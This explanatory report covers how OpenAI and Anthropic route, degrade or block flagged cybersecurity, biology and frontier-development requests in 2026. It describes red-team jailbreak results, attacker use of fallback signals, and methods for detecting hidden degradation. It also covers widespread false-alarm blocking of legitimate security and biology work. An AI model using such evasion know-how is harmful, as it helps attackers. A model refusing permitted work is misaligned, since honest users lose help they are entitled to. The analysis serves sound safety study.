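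At first, only an early test version of the Codex command-line program told users when a request had been rerouted. OpenAI promised to add the notice to its other Codex products within days. Until then, API logs did show the name of the responding model, but users who didn't read them saw only a drop in quality, with no explanation. An honest programmer might spend hours looking for the fault in their own code or instructions. The missing notice also made it harder for attackers to learn that they had been rerouted, though they could have found out from the logs, as the customer on Hacker News did.

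In the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user complained that the remedy, an identity check, required a government document and a video selfie on top of the $2,400 a year they already paid. Another user, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, accused OpenAI of using false alarms about cybersecurity to take back access that people already had. These are complaints from annoyed customers and do not show how common the problem was.

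False alarms continued after the February episode. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects reports that users filed with OpenAI between February and April. One came from a person tidying up a user interface, and another from a person preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff replied to one report that it would help them tune the classifier. Vaughan also notes that rerouting creates a difficulty for companies that must document their work, because a session may run on a different model from the one they configured.

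### Extra checks and a voluntary retry

In February, OpenAI planned to move from checking accounts to checking individual requests "in most cases", but with GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, it checked both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models.

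A monitor that already caught most harmful requests could not catch ten times as many of them, so most of the increase must come from a broader definition of "potentially harmful" or from harmless requests. OpenAI accepted that the safeguards would cause friction for legitimate users and said it was starting conservatively.

OpenAI added a new layer of probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that the model is about to write something harmful, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The answer then resumes or ends. As in Anthropic's cascade, a false alarm from the first detector delays the answer instead of blocking it.

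According to OpenAI's help pages, a Codex user sees a warning during such a check that the request needs additional safety checks and may take longer. The user can wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. If the check fails, the user gets a notice that the content cannot be shown. If an account has recently sent many requests that look risky, OpenAI can check every request it sends to Sol or Terra, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology.

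OpenAI designed these checks to apply to an account across both Codex and ChatGPT, so a programmer whose work in Codex triggers the monitors may also get slower responses in ChatGPT. The checks end after a period that depends on recent use, and new activity that looks risky extends that period. Marking a response as wrongly blocked helps OpenAI improve the system but does not immediately lift the checks.

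With the retry, Codex no longer switches users to the weaker model automatically, as it did under the February design, and OpenAI promises that it "will not silently switch models through this control". Users who accept the retry know that they are moving to Luna. An attacker knows this too, but can learn just as much from Anthropic's refusals and OpenAI's block notices.

The retry also relies on a different kind of protection from the February fallback. The fallback relied on the GPT-5.2 models being weaker, as OpenAI did not consider them to have High cyber capability. Luna does have that rating. It is exempt from the extra-check procedure, but OpenAI still screens its conversations with a topical classifier and a safety reasoner. A harmful request may therefore fail on Luna because this monitoring stops it rather than because the model lacks the skill.

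OpenAI tested the full set of monitors on a mix of difficult real and artificial cases. Recall for cybersecurity was 80.6% overall, 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on responses. The test set differed from February's, so these numbers do not show whether detection improved.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It scored the best one by how many tasks Sol completed on a public cybersecurity benchmark. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's ability, whereas attackers who got past Anthropic's classifiers had lost much of the ability of that company's model. With blocking turned on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards,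 the rate for that attack fell to 0%.

An adaptive attacker would look for another attack. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours, and these appeared to preserve the model's capabilities. Some allowed the agent to carry out long tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities. AISI had advantages that a criminal would lack, including access to the exact wording of the policy, the safety reasoner's chain of thought and each classifier's verdict as soon as it was made. FAR.AI's toolkit found no such jailbreaks against Sol, and may be a better guide to what a casual attacker could do. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak AISI reported, and AISI expected to find more.

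Security workers again reported that the system treated their legitimate work as suspicious. In a July post, Vaughan (2026) lists complaints from Codex users, one of whom called the app "operationally unusable" for defending networks with GPT-5.6.

### Stricter treatment for suspected accounts

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rates the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If requests to Astra fell back to the previous generation, an attacker would still have Sol, which is rated High.

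OpenAI put more of its effort into the model's own refusals. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused therefore fell by about four-fifths. This is a large gain against the attacks in OpenAI's collection, but it may be smaller against people who study Astra and design new attacks. Astra also still needs the classifiers and account checks around it, because it failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

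Astra now refuses a broader range of cyber requests from users whom OpenAI considers higher-risk. OpenAI explains in the model's system card that it trained Astra to adjust its refusals this way. For these users, the monitors also examine a wider context to catch abuse spread over several conversations.

This design is less disruptive for a wrongly suspected programmer than the February one, which replaced the model altogether. The programmer keeps Astra's full ability for ordinary code and loses help mainly with tasks that could serve an attack. A security professional, whose work consists of such tasks, benefits much less from the change. OpenAI does not mention notifying users when it applies a stricter setting to them, so they may be unable to tell it from the model's normal caution.

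OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and that they might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work not obviously related to cybersecurity. Some of those interruptions come from separate monitors that check Astra's reasoning for signs that the model itself is exceeding its authority.

Trusted access has grown from a way of avoiding false alarms into a set of separate products. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for cybersecurity. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*, approval for Blue removed the system-level cyber safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model could still refuse some requests. Vetting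 therefore has to provide much of the protection that classifiers provide for other users, and an attacker who gets through it, or takes over an approved account, gains far more than from a single jailbreak.

As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a harsher response for businesses that use its models through the API, with no fallback to a weaker model. When suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can temporarily revoke access to the model, and requests return an error. Customers must contact support to regain access before a seven-day period ends.

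A business that serves many people can attach an anonymous identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then cut off only the suspected user, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one user's behaviour.

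## Claude Fable 5's visible fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, four months after OpenAI began rerouting Codex requests. The model has classifiers meant to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic considers this a far better experience for the user than a refusal.

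### One model, two products

Anthropic had kept an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its skill at hacking. From April 2026 it offered that model only through a programme called Project Glasswing, to a small group of organisations that protect important software. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company released a model of this class to the public less than three months after it had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

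The underlying model had not become safer in that time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. In a test that left out some of Firefox's other defences, Mythos 5 with safeguards off wrote a working exploit for the browser's JavaScript engine in 88.4% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5.

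Selling one model in two forms lets Anthropic offer the model's general abilities to everyone while restricting its use in a few fields. It also makes the public product depend heavily on detection, because an attacker who evades Fable 5's safeguards gains access to Mythos 5's abilities.

Like Anthropic's earlier system, the cyber safeguards use a cascade of a probe followed by a classifier. Anthropic weighted the training examples toward long agentic tasks because those make widespread abuse possible. Another new safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models, was at first invisible to users, but Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within days.

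### What users and developers see

Anthropic's apps switch to the weaker model automatically, show the user a notice, and label the response with the name of the model that wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user chooses Fable again. Switching back may trigger another fallback because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they choose whether to edit the request or send it to the weaker model.

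The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user can therefore lose access to Fable because of text that somebody else wrote.

Developers who reach the model through the API get a refusal by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the refusal arrives as a normal response with a code that usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology. A developer can then send the request to another model or have Anthropic's servers do so automatically. The default suits a company that has tested its product on one model and needs to know which model produced each answer. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer still gets the refusal.

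Being open about the switch also helps attackers. They learn at once from the notice that an attempt has failed, and they usually learn from the API which policy area they triggered. One of Anthropic's two measures to make this information less useful is to charge for some refusals even when the model has written nothing, which is meant to discourage large-scale attempts. As of September 2026, the charge applied to biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where Anthropic measures the fewest false alarms. Cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output are free, which suggests that more of them affect honest users.

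Anthropic also keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including that of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. It says it does not train models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it. The retention rule is still a drawback for all companies with confidential material, including those whose requests never trigger a classifier.

### The safety margin and four kinds of cyber use

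Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories, which it published in July when it brought Fable 5 back after a temporary withdrawal. In the table, "block" means Fable 5 does not answer, although Opus 4.8 may.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
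| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from false alarms |

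The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Once several widely available models can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic prefers to let Fable 5 find it too, because defenders gain more from knowing about it than attackers do. The classifiers therefore need revising as other companies' models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same.

Anthropic uses a safety margin that lets a request pass only if it looks very clearly safe, so it also blocks many low-risk requests. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

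The margin catches harmful requests that look somewhat safer than they are. It also limits what weak jailbreaks can obtain. An attacker who shifts a request slightly past the line gets an answer that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable giving, and needs a much stronger technique to reach the dangerous material. Anthropic classified all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

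The buffer burdens honest users, especially people who defend computer systems, because their work falls mostly in the two middle categories. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for this work, with fewer restrictions for those who pass a check called the Cyber Verification Program.

### When a weaker answer beats a refusal

Whether a provider should answer in full, fall back or refuse depends on how likely the request is to be harmful. Let p be that probability. An honest user gains V from an answer, and a malicious user does harm H to other people with it. The subscripts s and w stand for the strong and the weak model. The expected values of the three responses are

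full answer: (1 − p)V_s − pH_s

fallback: (1 − p)V_w − pH_w

refusal: 0.

Fallback is better than a full answer when the harm it avoids outweighs the usefulness it gives up, that is, when

p / (1 − p) > (V_s − V_w) / (H_s − H_w).

Refusal is better than fallback when

p / (1 − p) > V_w / H_w.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest request yields a value of 1 if the strong model answers and 0.8 if the weak model does, while a misused answer causes harm of 100 from the strong model and 20 from the weak one. Fallback is then better than a full answer once the probability of misuse, p, exceeds about 0.25%, and refusal is better than fallback above about 3.8%. A provider that could only answer in full or refuse would start refusing at about 1%.

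Adding a fallback therefore changes the outcome for two groups of users. Those whose requests have a p between 1% and 3.8% get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Those whose requests have a p between 0.25% and 1% are worse off, because they get a weaker answer instead of a full one. A mistaken fallback harms an honest user much less than a mistaken refusal, so the provider can justify flagging far more requests, which is an argument for a wide safety margin.

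This also means that nearly everyone who gets a fallback should be innocent. Even if the provider estimates every probability perfectly, at least 96% of requests in the band from 0.25% to 3.8% are harmless. Low precision is a sign of bad design in a system that refuses or bans people, but in this model, high precision in the fallback would mean the provider had set its threshold too high.

Fallback has a useful range only if the weak model keeps a smaller share of the strong model's harm than of its value. If the weak model's harm were 80 instead of 20, the two thresholds would meet at 1% and the provider would do just as well with refusals alone.

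Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 suggest that the remaining danger varies greatly from task to task.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of Mythos 5's score that Opus 4.8 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10% |
| Steps completed toward exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% | 51% |
| Finding new flaws in open-source software and taking at least a first step toward exploiting them | 32.4% | 18.2% | 56% |
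| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 93% |

If harm were proportional to these scores and Opus 4.8 kept 80% of the value, fallback would help a lot against someone writing browser exploits and not at all against someone reproducing known flaws. But test scores are only a rough guide to harm. Help with reproducing a known flaw gives an attacker less uplift because other tools can provide it. Opus 4.8 also has its own safeguards, which stop some of the requests that Fable 5 passes on.

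Adaptive attackers cause a different problem. The provider can only estimate p from how a request looks, and an attacker can change that. In the example above, the provider would refuse a request that looks 5% likely to be harmful. If the attacker rewords the request and the estimate falls to 0.1%, the strong model answers it in full.

Disguised harmful requests also raise the true probability, p, that a request resembling them is harmful. If 10 of 10,000 requests of some ordinary kind are harmful, p is 0.1% and everyone should get a full answer. If attackers disguise 30 more harmful requests as this kind, p rises to about 0.4%, and the provider should send the whole group to the weaker model. The provider will not know this until it discovers the disguise. One reason for a wide safety margin is to allow for such attacks in advance.

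### What testers found before the launch

Anthropic first tested whether the classifiers detect undisguised attacks. It ran Fable 5 on its cyber evaluations in a mode that blocks flagged responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and the model made no progress. In the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

They did so after an average of 27 turns, however, in a test that allows up to 300. An attacker using the model as an agent may therefore get some work from the strong model before the switch, and Opus 4.8 then continues the same conversation with the earlier turns in its context. Anthropic found no progress, which suggests that the early turns help an attacker little in these tests. The classifiers would have to react sooner to block tasks whose hard steps come first.

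To test resistance to evasion, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals. It had up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. It completed 5% of the tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards.

This result is good evidence that the classifiers are harder to evade than the earlier ones, but it overstates how much they hinder an attacker in practice. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do. In the apps, flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, and the same automated attacker completed more than half of the tasks with that model. The fallback restricts access to the capabilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8. It was never meant to block tasks as simple as these, some of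 which only involved encrypting files on a remote server.

Outside testers then looked for jailbreaks through a bug bounty run with the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's launch post reports more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. According to the system card, participants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards. They made about 100,000 attempts in roughly 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single simple task. In a smaller private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

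Zero successes in n independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For universal jailbreaks in the public competition, this upper limit is 0.003% per attempt. For the private competition it is 0.15%, and at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The private test on the actual product therefore rules out very little alone, and most of the evidence of robustness comes from the public test, which used a stand-in.

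Anthropic acknowledges further limits. Participants had no API access, which prevented heavily automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. A real attacker can automate attacks through the API and rewind conversations, but risks losing the account by triggering the classifiers thousands of times.

AISI got further in less time. Its testers had the final version of the cyber safeguards, and within a few hours they found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task as an agent, but not to complete a long task reliably. Anthropic calls this progress toward a universal jailbreak. AISI was still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale, and it warned against comparing the result with its tests of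 other models because the testing time was short and the setting was new.

Other testers had mixed results:

- Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox, after five days spent adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version.
- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware written and failed.
- A partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 published jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none.

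Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and the results fit that modest forecast. Published techniques and casual attempts fail, while skilled teams make progress within days. The fallback does not slow a successful attacker, since it takes effect only when the classifiers trigger. Anthropic depends on noticing such attacks afterwards and retraining.

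### Blocking nearly all biology

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. A working biologist would have encountered the weaker model constantly, and most other people almost never, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back to it for most requests about biology and chemistry.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its author triggered a downgrade by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch. Anthropic had fixed that case by the time the article appeared.

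The classifiers also flagged people who were not asking about biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable 5 to translate salmon, a widely used program for analysing gene activity that he wrote and maintains, into another programming language. He had prepared detailed instructions, but Fable 5 immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already translated several other programs with Opus models, so he could still do the work, but he got nothing from the new model he had hoped to test.

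Anthropic's standard measure of excessive caution hardly captures such cases. It is the share of harmless questions on sensitive subjects that a model declines. Fable 5, tested through the API with its classifiers and model switching on, declined 0.01%, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. A fallback presumably counts as an answer, since Opus 4.8 answers the questions Fable 5 passes on. A provider that uses fallbacks needs to count them separately, or it will underestimate how often its safeguards affect harmless requests.

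Anthropic had reasons to be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity. In one test, six teams using Mythos 5 designed ways to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Six teams are too few to confirm this, but Anthropic concluded that the model might now replace world-class experts in a few areas and could help a well-funded group develop new biological weapons.

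The decision makes sense under the model above. If H, the strong model's potential harm, is 10,000 instead of 100 and the other numbers stay the same, fallback is better than a full answer once about one request in 50,000 is harmful. At that threshold, a provider whose classifier cannot yet separate schoolwork from weapons research would send nearly all requests to the weaker model. The result depends heavily on H, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

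Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The company instead improved the classifier after the launch. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in much more detail, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier.

The new version, released in early August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gives doctors and nurses more support. It still falls back to the weaker model for virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

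If the new classifier catches as many harmful requests as the old one, the share of flagged requests that are harmful has risen nearly sevenfold. Anthropic checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It has not published the classifier's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came purely from distinguishing harmful requests more accurately or partly from accepting more risk.

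Better classifiers will not remove the problem for researchers, because the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating a toxic component of snake venom. A request for such work looks the same whoever sends it. Anthropic therefore relies on checking who these users are, through a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations.

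In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that summer, after Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often.

### Fallback in later Claude models

Anthropic has since built fallback into its stronger models as a regular feature and adjusts it to each model's abilities. The settings in the table come from its help pages for the Fable models and from its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*.

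| Flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Developing frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | No fallback | Opus 5 answers |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The fallback model now depends on the subject of the request. Opus 5, which Anthropic released after Fable 5, can take over biology requests because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long biological research tasks that worry the company most. Opus 5 has its own fallback for cybersecurity, so those requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Choosing the fallback by subject can preserve more value for honest users than sending every flagged request to the same old model.

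Falling back to Opus 5 now makes little difference for ordinary work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* cites an index of economically useful tasks on which Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5, with fallback on, scored 60. Someone whose question about a blood test is sent to Opus 5 by mistake probably loses little. A virologist loses much more, because Opus 5 lacks the ability they want.

The same article reports that Opus 5 falls back on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5. Anthropic lets it scan source code for flaws and reserves the fallback for requests such as writing exploits and penetration testing. The company also says it is working to reduce false alarms on the Opus models by considering how much it trusts each account. In terms of the derivation, a good record lowers the estimate of p for every request a customer makes, which also makes trusted accounts more valuable to steal.

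Requests that try to extract a model's reasoning are the exception to the general move toward fallback. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent requests suspected of distillation to Opus 4.8. It now blocks attempts to extract reasoning on all these models and does not explain the change. A likely reason is that a weaker model's reasoning is also worth copying, so falling back would prevent little of the harm. Honest developers can trigger the block by telling the model to write out its thinking before it answers, but they can usually get what they need by asking for a short explanation instead.

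Opus 5.5 needed biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it was more capable in biology than Opus 5. As cheaper models improve, more of them will need a fallback, and Anthropic will have to keep an older model in service that is useful but weak enough to be safe.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) keeps the original division between a restricted public model and an otherwise identical one for approved organisations. Anthropic has expanded its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It still tells users of Fable 5.2 to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity work, even for routine tasks, and advises professional biologists and drug developers against using the public model.

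## Claude Fable 5's hidden reduction of answer quality and its reversal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a safeguard that, without notifying users, made the model give weaker help to people building frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page system card but not in the launch post, which listed the other subjects its classifiers covered. Within about 48 hours, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

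### How Anthropic weakened the answers

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text of the system card. The safeguard targeted work such as pretraining pipelines (the software for a model's first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic named three methods as examples:

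- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. The system could, for example, add an instruction to keep the answer general.
- Steering vectors change the model's activations as it runs. The system replaces the activations h at some layer with h + αv, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength of the push.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. The provider can then apply the change only to flagged requests.

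With all three, Fable 5 still writes the answer, so the logs that revealed OpenAI's rerouting to GPT-5.2 would have shown nothing unusual.

Changing a model while it runs can do more damage than intended. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of this kind of change caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by apparent distress in the model's output. It says the launched version did not increase those signs of distress.

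Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average number of requests each, at least 30% of their requests would have received weakened help. The real share was probably lower, since companies that train models tend to be heavy users, but the effect on a few customers would still have been large despite the small overall percentage.

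Some press reports misdescribed the hidden safeguard. WinBuzzer (2026) called it "anti-distillation", but it applied to people asking Claude for engineering help, not to people using its answers to copy the model. Fable 5 visibly passed suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 from the start. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic introduced that switch later to replace it.

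Developers could also use weakened answers against distillation, because the new model would be trained on them. The news site TechInformed reports that Google has described real-time defences meant to degrade the performance of models trained on Gemini's outputs.

### The argument for secrecy

Anthropic explained its reasoning on June 11 in a statement from its ClaudeDevs account, which frb1 reposted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. When a safeguard is visible, attackers can see when they have hit a boundary and adapt. The provider must therefore make it robust to probing, which takes time and means flagging more harmless requests. Anthropic believed a hidden safeguard could be narrower, cause very few false alarms and be ready sooner.

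A visible response, such as Fable 5's fallback notice, reveals the boundary. There is good evidence that attackers can use such signals, at least when they automate their attacks. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) cites an automated attack by AISI on Anthropic's classifiers that relies on learning which attempts were flagged.

How much the signal helps attackers is harder to establish. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, tracked one automated attack tool against a filter that refused harmful prompts. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% did so on the first attempt, 36% by the third and all of them by the fifth. They attribute the rise to what the tool learned from refusals. But they counted only successful attacks, so the total had to reach 100%, and they didn't compare the results with those of attackers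 who received no refusals. Persistence alone could explain part of the rise, as it did in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues.

The claim that secrecy allows a narrower safeguard is plausible, since a provider that expects people to probe the boundary needs a wider margin around it. However, the 0.03% figure measures only how often the safeguard would act. It doesn't show that Anthropic achieved few false alarms, because every one of those requests could have been harmless.

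Anthropic also did not apply the argument consistently. In biology, it launched quickly by using a visible safeguard that sent most requests to the weaker model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* asks why, if hidden responses are harder to jailbreak, Anthropic did not use them for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible reason is that a deliberately poor answer about a medical problem or a security flaw could hurt an honest user who relied on it.

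### Whether attackers could notice

An attacker can still measure the quality of answers when the reduction is hidden. One commenter on the forum post argued that a capable lab could learn what degraded answers look like and compare new answers with them. Another replied that if Fable 5 gives an outstanding answer only some of the time, a mediocre one is weak evidence of degradation.

Both are right, and the question is how many attempts the comparison takes. Suppose the full model solves a test problem with probability a and the degraded model never solves it. After n failures in a row, the attacker can be fairly sure that the model is degraded once

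(1 − a)ⁿ < 0.05.

This takes 5 attempts if a is 50% and 29 if it is 10%. With a visible notice it takes one.

A milder reduction is harder to detect. If the full model solves 80% of problems and the degraded model solves 60%, an attacker needs about 33 attempts to tell them apart at the error rates researchers usually accept. If the degraded model solves 75%, the attacker needs about 440. But such a small reduction would hardly slow a rival's research, so a provider has to accept a greater risk of detection to make the reduction effective.

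Hiding the reduction in answer quality forces attackers to send more requests for each probe, which gives the provider more chances to notice them. But honest users may produce similar traffic, because they also repeat difficult questions and keep the best answer.

The developers Anthropic most wanted to hinder were probably among those best able to detect the safeguard. They have money and engineers, and much of their work has measurable results, such as the speed of training code. Hidden degradation would be more effective against casual attackers and against automated tools that need a clear signal after every attempt.

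### What secrecy costs honest users

Users who can see that a classifier has wrongly flagged their request can rephrase it, choose another model or complain. If the provider secretly weakens the answer instead, users don't know that the classifier caused the problem, and the provider loses reports that would help correct it. For example, users complained about the visible biology fallbacks, and Anthropic greatly reduced them two months after launch. The forum post also warns that a provider could gradually widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders noticing.

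One commenter there described a false alarm after the safeguard became visible. Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 while the commenter was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the notification. This suggests that some false alarms affect users little, but also that users cannot rely on answer quality alone to detect them.

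Hidden degradation can also corrupt research, and Understanding AI reports that critics worried about its effect on academics who measure what models can do. Suppose a model would normally solve 80% of the tasks in a 100-task test, but 20 of the tasks trigger the safeguard and its success rate on those falls from 80% to 60%. Its overall score would fall to 76%, and the researcher would mistake the four-point drop for a real weakness in the model. By comparison, Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by only 1.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. Once fallbacks are visible, researchers can at least separate the answers by the model that wrote them.

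The problem also affects AI safety researchers, who train models and examine their internals with many of the same tools as frontier developers. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard.

Users who suspected that a poor answer had been deliberately weakened would usually have been wrong. Suppose 5% of normal answers about machine learning are poor, compared with 80% of weakened ones. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, a poor answer has about a 1 in 200 chance of having been weakened. For a customer with 30% of requests affected, the chance is about 87%. Users could not tell which group they were in, so even those the safeguard never affected had reason to suspect that Fable 5's mistakes were deliberate.

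### The criticism and the reversal

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, was among the strongest critics of the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that gets less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for cybersecurity and biology, and suspected that the company was protecting its competitive position more than safety.

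Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

Other critics objected to the restriction itself, which would remain even if Anthropic told users about it. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while holding others back. He argued that this would advance the frontier anyway and increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who previously co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought concentrating these capabilities would slow scientific progress.

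Anthropic's original reason was to avoid speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected the least scrupulous developers to ignore the ban. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic later also cited national security and said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

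On June 10, Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests would get the same visible treatment as those about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also told users how to report mistakes, including through an appeal form for API requests. OpenAI later similarly promised not to switch models silently during its extra checks.

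Anthropic conceded that a visible safeguard would be easier to work around, so keeping it robust would mean more false alarms while the company improved its classifiers. It did not estimate how many more. If the visible version flagged ten times as many requests as the hidden one was meant to, it would still affect only 0.3% of traffic, and affected users would know their requests had been flagged.

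The change addressed objections to the secrecy but not to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it had not fully restored trust.

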